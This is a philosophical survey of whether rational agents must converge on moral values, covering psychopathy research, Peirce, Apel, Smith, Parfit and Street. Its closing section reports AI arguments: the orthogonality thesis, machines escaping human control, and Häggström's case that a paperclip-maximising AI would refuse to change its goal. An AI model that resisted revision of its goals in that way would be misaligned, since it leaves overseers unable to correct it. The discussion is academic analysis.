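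Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove this incentive. They tested 109 offenders in prison, with varying degrees of psychopathy, and compared them with healthy people outside prison. They told participants that half of the acts on a list were wrong whatever the rules said, and asked them to pick out which, so nobody could look virtuous by condemning everything. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict his performance, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

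Levy thinks this goes too far. He says the new version asked people what others would consider wrong, which an anthropologist can answer about a society whose morality she rejects. The task was also easier because participants knew that exactly half the acts belonged in each group. He reports that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in the answers, and that offenders with greater emotional deficits did worse. Levy infers that psychopaths may have learned how people use moral words without believing the judgments themselves.

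The larger study is better evidence against the claim that psychopaths cannot tell the two kinds of offence apart, especially since Blair had only ten people in each group. A 2013 review by Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, which also covered five other kinds of test, found that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgment seem subtle. But neither experiment tested whether the offenders took the means to their ends or had consistent preferences, and a person's ability to sort offences need not match their ability to plan.

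Other research suggests that many psychopaths reason badly about what to do. *Risky decisions and response reversal* reports that psychopathic participants tended to choose badly in a gambling task where people draw cards from several decks and must learn which decks lose money in the long run. Heidi Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that psychopaths' practical reason is impaired, and that rationalists can explain psychopaths' moral failings as well as their opponents can. Jeanette Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, likewise finds rationalism perfectly compatible with the evidence. *On Rational Amoralists*, by contrast, argues that calling such people irrational either conflicts with the evidence or is conceptually problematic.

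If Maibom is right, actual psychopaths are poor examples of a coherent immoralist. But this would not show that their bad planning causes their cruelty, or that learning to plan better would make them kinder, since it might only make them harder to catch.

Finding a psychopath who planned well would not settle the matter either, because Gewirth and Korsgaard claim that an immoral agent is committed to a principle he rejects, not that he will notice this. A man can be good at business and have inconsistent beliefs all his life. Refuting them would require showing that the psychopath's attitudes are consistent, and a test of how he classifies offences cannot show this.

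Allen Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, recommends another defence, on which emotions are part of how people respond to reasons. A man who feels nothing at the sight of someone in pain would then have a rational defect even if his logic and planning were perfect. This may well be true of the reasons that Parfit and Scanlon believe in. But it builds feeling into rationality, so Caligula could fail to be rational in this sense and still make no mistake about the means to his ends.

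## Whether reasoning agents must come to share values

If rationality required only coherence, Caligula could keep his one aim forever. Some philosophers think he would lose it if he reasoned well enough. They believe in convergence, the claim that agents who reasoned perfectly from full information would come to hold the same values, whatever values they started with. If they are right, and the shared values rule out slavery, enough reasoning would lead the planter to free his slaves.

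Suppose that a planter and an abolitionist both learned every relevant fact, made no mistakes, and ended up agreeing that slavery is wrong. Their agreement could have several explanations:

- Good reasoning may lead to certain aims from any starting point, so that anyone who kept the planter's aims would be reasoning badly.
- There may be moral facts that both men discovered, just as two people who count the primes below a hundred both find twenty-five.
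- Both men are human. They had parents, feel pain and find it hard to watch a child suffer, and they may have agreed for that reason once they stopped deceiving themselves.

Agreement that comes from human nature does not show that all reasoning agents must agree. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) points out that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, although their brains were nearly identical. If people with such similar brains came to share values, we would learn little about other kinds of reasoners. Moral facts could support the claim that reasoning agents must agree, but only if every good enough reasoner could discover those facts and would change its aims as a result. A slaveholder who discovered that slavery was wrong and did not care would share an abolitionist's opinion but not his values.

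### Why belief is the easier case

Two doctors disagree about whether a village well is spreading a fever. One gives this a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8. They then see test results that are 1000 times as likely if the well is to blame as if it is not. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, each doctor should multiply his odds by 1000:

| | Doctor who starts at 0.2 | Doctor who starts at 0.8 |
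|---|---|---|
| Odds before the tests | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 |
| Odds after the tests | 250 | 4000 |
| Probability after the tests | 250 / 251 ≈ 0.996 | 4000 / 4001 ≈ 0.9998 |

The gap between the doctors shrinks from 0.6 to less than 0.004 only if they agree on how strongly the results favour the claim and neither starts at 0 or 1. A doctor who suspects that someone faked the tests may hardly change his mind. So coherence does not guarantee agreement even about facts. But the doctors can usually collect more evidence, and the well affects what they find regardless of what they hoped to find.

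Suppose that the second doctor wants the villagers dead so that he can have their land. He draws the same conclusion about the well from the tests as his colleague does, and he uses it to stop anyone from closing the well. No result the tests could have given would count against either doctor's aim.

Perhaps people could revise their aims in some other way. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote Vassend's remark that nothing in formal decision theory prevents a person from updating his utilities instead of his probabilities. But being allowed to change an aim does not establish which changes would be improvements. Beliefs improve by becoming true, and Smith admits that wanting something for its own sake has no obvious equivalent.

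Williams thought that imagination could correct some desires. If the second doctor vividly pictured the villagers' deaths, he might find that he did not want them. Smith interprets this as a requirement of coherence, under which a person who enjoys imagining something should also be disposed to bring it about. The requirement might correct a doctor who was horrified by what he imagined, but not one who enjoyed it.

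### Agreement in the long run

Charles Sanders Peirce, whose community of inquirers Apel borrowed, thought that investigators would eventually agree on any question with a clear meaning. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he describes scientists who measure the speed of light in different ways, one from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons. Their results differ at first but converge as each improves his method. Peirce says that "a force outside of themselves" carries investigators to the same conclusion, however opposed their original views. He defines truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is "fated" to agree on in the end.

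Peirce did not think that just any agreement makes an opinion true. People might accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the human race lasts, and it would still not be the opinion that enough investigation would produce. If another species later investigated the question, it would reach the true opinion. So on Peirce's theory, slavery would not be just even if slaveholders persuaded everyone on earth that it was.

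Catherine Legg defends Peirce's theory against critics who call it incoherent, too realist about convergence, or not realist enough. But even if her defence succeeds, it does not extend the theory to people's aims. The scientists' results converge because the speed of light does not depend on what they expect, and nobody has shown what would make the two doctors' aims converge. Peirce called the expectation of agreement a "cheerful hope" that followers of science share.

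Apel extended this hope to ethics. He thought that an ideal community of arguers would agree about which norms are right as well as about which statements are true. He called this final consensus a regulative idea, meaning a goal that arguers have to aim at but can never fully reach. As *Transcendental pragmatics* reports, Albrecht Wellmer made three objections:

- A final opinion would require a God's-eye view of the world, although Apel claimed to have left such metaphysics behind.
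- Human beings are finite and will always describe the world in different vocabularies, so they will never stop disputing what is true.
- The consensus would require complete transparency, absolute knowledge and moral perfection. Human history would then be over, so the consensus makes no sense as a goal for human beings.

Apel denied that he required such perfection and agreed that requiring it would be absurd. He can also say that a goal may guide people who never reach it, as perfect accuracy guides a surveyor. But a surveyor can tell she is getting closer because her repeated measurements vary less. People who argue about values need a comparable sign that their views are improving and not merely becoming more alike.

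*Transcendental pragmatics* suggests giving up the idea of a final truth and asking only that people move away from views they can recognise as less reasonable. This is easier to accept, but it no longer promises convergence, because people who abandon less reasonable views may still end up with different ones. The planter's opinions improved when he debated with his tutor and gave up the claim that slaves are helpless, but the two men still disagreed about slavery.

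Apel's school also limits what the consensus would cover. It treats claims about rightness as claims about justice and fairness, mainly for settling conflicts, not about values. Farmers who reached an ideal consensus might therefore agree on how to share a stream but still differ about what makes a life worth living.

### What fully rational agents would want

Smith gave convergence a more central role. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that what people have reason to do depends on what all fully rational agents would want. He accepted Williams's requirements of true beliefs and correct deliberation. He added that a fully rational agent is free of depression and apathy, and wants her desires to be coherent and justified as a whole. David Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, attributes two claims to Smith:

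1. There are reasons for action only if fully rational agents would converge in their desires.
2. We have grounds for some confidence that they would.

Smith was talking about all possible agents, not just those who exist. Suppose everyone alive wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. Their agreement would still be an accident, because there could have been people who all wanted something else. If reasons depended on what actual people agree on, different things would be right if different people existed, and Smith wanted to rule out that kind of relativism.

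Agents can agree in several ways, some of which have nothing to do with morality. Caligula and his opposite, Clara, might agree about what each of them has reason to do and still want opposite things. Smith meant that rational agents would have the same desires, but he counted two people as having the same desire if each wants the larger slice of cake for himself. As Sobel notes, agents who all wanted only their own pleasure would have the same desires in this sense. So would Albert and Brenda if each wanted the medicine for themselves. Smith therefore also needed the shared desires to be for the right things, such as people flourishing or receiving equal concern and respect.

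*Convergence and the agent's point of view* (Howard 2024) examines a tension in *The Moral Problem*, which holds that ideal agents would want the same things but also allows parents special reasons to care for their own children. Two mothers who each put their own child first have the same desire in one sense, but they may still compete for the last hospital bed.

### Tastes and ideals

Smith prefers beer to wine, and nobody expects perfect reasoning to change this. He explains such differences by treating a person's tastes as part of her circumstances, so he could agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to visit a good wine bar. Sobel thinks this is a strength of the theory because it lets Smith accept differences in taste without giving up convergence.

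But people do not treat all their preferences this way. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. He calls preferences like the second ideals. A planter might treat owning slaves as a matter of taste and say that people who dislike it need not do it, but an abolitionist wants not to own slaves even if he would enjoy it.

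Sobel concludes that Smith's rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then agree on all the ideals, including personal ones. For example, someone may want to dress fashionably even when she does not feel like it, without thinking that people who dress badly are irrational. For full convergence, she would have to either lose this ideal or find that reason requires it of everyone.

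Smith could have avoided this problem by claiming only that rational agents would agree about very general things, such as wanting to avoid mistakes. But Sobel points out that such agreement would be neither interesting nor moral, since the planter also wants to avoid mistakes.

### Whether reasons depend on convergence

Smith gave two arguments for his claim that there are no reasons without convergence. One is that people who dispute whether there is a reason to do something must be talking about the same thing. If reasons varied with each person's desires, "there is a reason" would mean one thing when the planter said it and another when the tutor did. Sobel answers that both men can be talking about *the planter's* reasons. On Williams's view, those reasons depend on what the planter would want if he deliberated soundly. Either man can be wrong about that, just as someone can be wrong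 about the effects of red wine on the body.

Smith also argued that without convergence, reasons would rest on whatever a person happened to want, and that such an arbitrary fact could not justify anything. Sobel replies that liking chocolate ice cream better than vanilla gives him a reason to choose it, whatever other rational agents prefer. He finds it hard to believe that he would have no reason to avoid pain if rational agents somewhere failed to converge. *Converging on values* (1999) is also pessimistic about convergence, and concludes that if there are reasons at all, we should doubt either Smith's account of them or his insistence that they are the same for everyone.

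Smith has since accepted part of this criticism. He now thinks he was wrong to require convergence for non-moral reasons, because differences in what people want leave them free to decide how to live. He still thinks that moral reasons hold for every agent and so depend on convergence.

### Shinger and Shcanlon

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith expected moral argument to bring about convergence. As people gave up opinions they could not support, their beliefs about what is desirable would move closer together. Their desires would follow, because it is incoherent to believe something is desirable and not to want it.

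He now calls this attempt a failure. To explain why, he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each tests his own moral opinions against one another, considers the other philosopher's premises, and rejects them for reasons that satisfy him. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks that morality consists of principles people could justify to one another.

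If two agents fail to converge and only one is reasoning ideally, the other must have started from bad premises. But Smith cannot define bad premises as those that lead away from what is really desirable, because on his analysis what is really desirable depends on what ideal reasoners would agree to want. He had earlier suggested that people who failed to converge might be guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he could not explain what these faults were without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach.

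Smith still believes in a more limited convergence, in which reasoning agents come to share the desires to help and not to interfere. He derives these desires from the nature of an ideal agent, which avoids the circularity, but the planter can still resist the step from concern for his own capacities to concern for everyone's.

### Parfit's hope

In *On What Matters*, Parfit claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He thought they would agree because they can recognise truths about what matters. He also thought that if people would still disagree deeply under those ideal conditions, it would be hard to believe that they could recognise such truths at all.

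In 1984 Derek Parfit was hopeful about moral agreement, but less definite than he later became. He thought that ethics without religion was too young for anyone to predict whether people would all reach agreement, "as in Mathematics". According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*, he was very conscious in that later book of the disagreements among his fellow philosophers. He argued that the improved versions of three apparently opposed moral theories support the same principles. These are the ones that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws, that nobody could reasonably reject, and that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.

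Baumann compares this result with a problem in the philosophy of science, where two theories may fit exactly the same evidence but explain it in incompatible ways. Philosophers have traditionally used that possibility to argue against realism. So even if Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists agreed about which acts are wrong, they might still disagree about why, and Parfit's comparison would not show they had found a moral fact.

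Parfit's result also concerns people who already accept that everyone matters. If he is right, many of them will reach the same principles. The planter does not accept that everyone matters, and he needs some reason to do so before he can join them.

### Street on where an agent starts

Street thinks people who start from different values may reason perfectly and never agree. A person can give up one of her values because it conflicts with others, but she must judge it by some value she holds at the time. If Caligula reconsiders his aim, he will use standards he already has, and those favour suffering.

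In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she also argues that human beings agree as much as they do partly because natural selection has strongly influenced what they value. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants than those who did not, which helps explain why nearly everyone thinks people should care for their children. Charles Darwin thought that if human beings had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

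Street then asks realists how natural selection is related to the moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, natural selection could have led people to those truths only by a remarkable coincidence. If realists reply that recognising moral truths helped our ancestors survive, she offers a simpler explanation. Caring for children, for example, helped families survive whether or not it was morally right.

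Parfit replied that evolution gave people a general ability to respond to reasons, which they can apply to questions that never affected anyone's survival. Our ancestors had no use for theorems about infinite sets, for example, but people who had learned to reason about other things eventually proved them. The argument is weaker for values because mathematicians can usually check one another's proofs, whereas Shinger and Shcanlon reject each other's premises.

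Street's argument does not rule out convergence. Korsgaard could accept all of Street's claims about evolution and still hold that any creature that values something must value humanity. Street denies that valuing as such commits anyone to particular values, but she has to answer Korsgaard's regress argument to defend this. If Street is right about evolution, though, agreement among human beings is poor evidence that other reasoners would share their values.

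### What actual agreement and disagreement show

Smith thought history supported convergence, because moral argument tends to produce agreement. He believed the best explanation was that people were discovering moral truths that are far from obvious. People who disagree often share words like "cruel" and "brave", which already express a good deal of agreement. Argument has also helped end disputes that once looked hopeless. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* explains why a moral realist might welcome such evidence. If realism is committed to convergence, realists must hold that reasonable people could settle most moral disagreements by argument.

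Sobel objects that much moral agreement had other causes. Some people reached it through mistakes of fact and logic, or because their audience was in no position to object. Others already shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary, or listened to persuasive speakers. Descendants of planters condemn slavery today, but they grew up after a war, under different laws and with different schoolbooks. Abolitionists had good arguments, but many of those arguments relied on the Bible, and an argument from religious authority tells us little about what perfectly informed reasoners would conclude without it.

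To support his claim, Smith would need examples of people from radically different cultures who came to agree because they had the facts right and reasoned well. Sobel thinks Smith has not provided any.

Disagreement is weak evidence too. Planters had money at stake and often held false beliefs about the people they enslaved, so their disagreement with abolitionists does not show what either side would think under ideal conditions. Disagreement among careful and well-informed moral philosophers counts for more. Many of them have studied one another's arguments for decades and still disagree, though they are not ideal reasoners.

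Convergence is a claim about every possible reasoner, so even unanimous agreement among human beings could not establish it. A single possible agent who reasoned perfectly and kept his cruel aims would refute it. Parfit could say that Caligula does not reason perfectly because he fails to respond to other people's pain. But if an agent counts as reasoning perfectly only when he reaches the right values, convergence becomes true by definition. Sobel says that securing agreement this way builds the conclusion into the account of good deliberation.

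### Artificial agents

Writers on artificial intelligence discuss the same question because a machine need not share human biology. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal however intelligent or unintelligent it was. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On his view, a highly intelligent machine could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allows that a very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

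Bostrom's thesis follows quite easily from his definition of intelligence, and it leaves much of the older debate open. He says it does not depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. It could be true even if there were moral facts that moved everyone who fully understood them, because a machine might plan superbly but lack the ability to understand those facts. Parfit could therefore accept the thesis and still say the machine ignores good reasons.

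The thesis is also a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people wrongly infer from it the much stronger claim that hostile machines are likely. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that extremely intelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as theoretical models and as physical machines.

The philosopher David Chalmers contrasts two expectations about intelligent machines. If Hume was right, a machine could have any values, however intelligent and rational it was. If Kant was right that a fully rational being is fully moral, and if greater intelligence brings greater rationality, then machines that became far more intelligent might also become far more moral. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. He notes that Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality,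 which an intelligent machine could lack. An article from Oxford University Press (2015) adds that Kantian convergence would apply only to agents with conscious goals and values, and that a machine might be extremely effective without them.

Müller and Cannon think that a common argument about the danger of AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its premises are that superintelligent machines would escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise requires general intelligence, like a human being's but greater, while the second is true only if intelligence means skill at achieving given goals. A generally intelligent machine could presumably think about its goals, as people do. They ask why, if a machine built to win at the board game Go could work out that killing everyone would help it win, it could not also work out that some things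 matter more than winning.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argues that a machine could consider changing its goal and decide against it. Suppose a machine that wants only to make paperclips asks whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips would result from each, so it should usually keep its present goal.

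This is Street's point about starting values, and it is a good reply to the suggestion that reflection alone would improve the machine. But Häggström concedes that the argument assumes the machine can have a stable goal of this kind. He would be wrong if there were moral facts, every sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and every agent that discovered them had to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold. He also mentions an intermediate possibility, that intelligent agents would settle on one of a limited number of goals, depending on where they began.

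Agents can also come to share a goal without any such discovery. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the paperclip maker unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker agrees because agreeing will produce more paperclips than refusing. Developers can also train several AI systems to endorse the same principles, but different training could have made the systems agree on something else.
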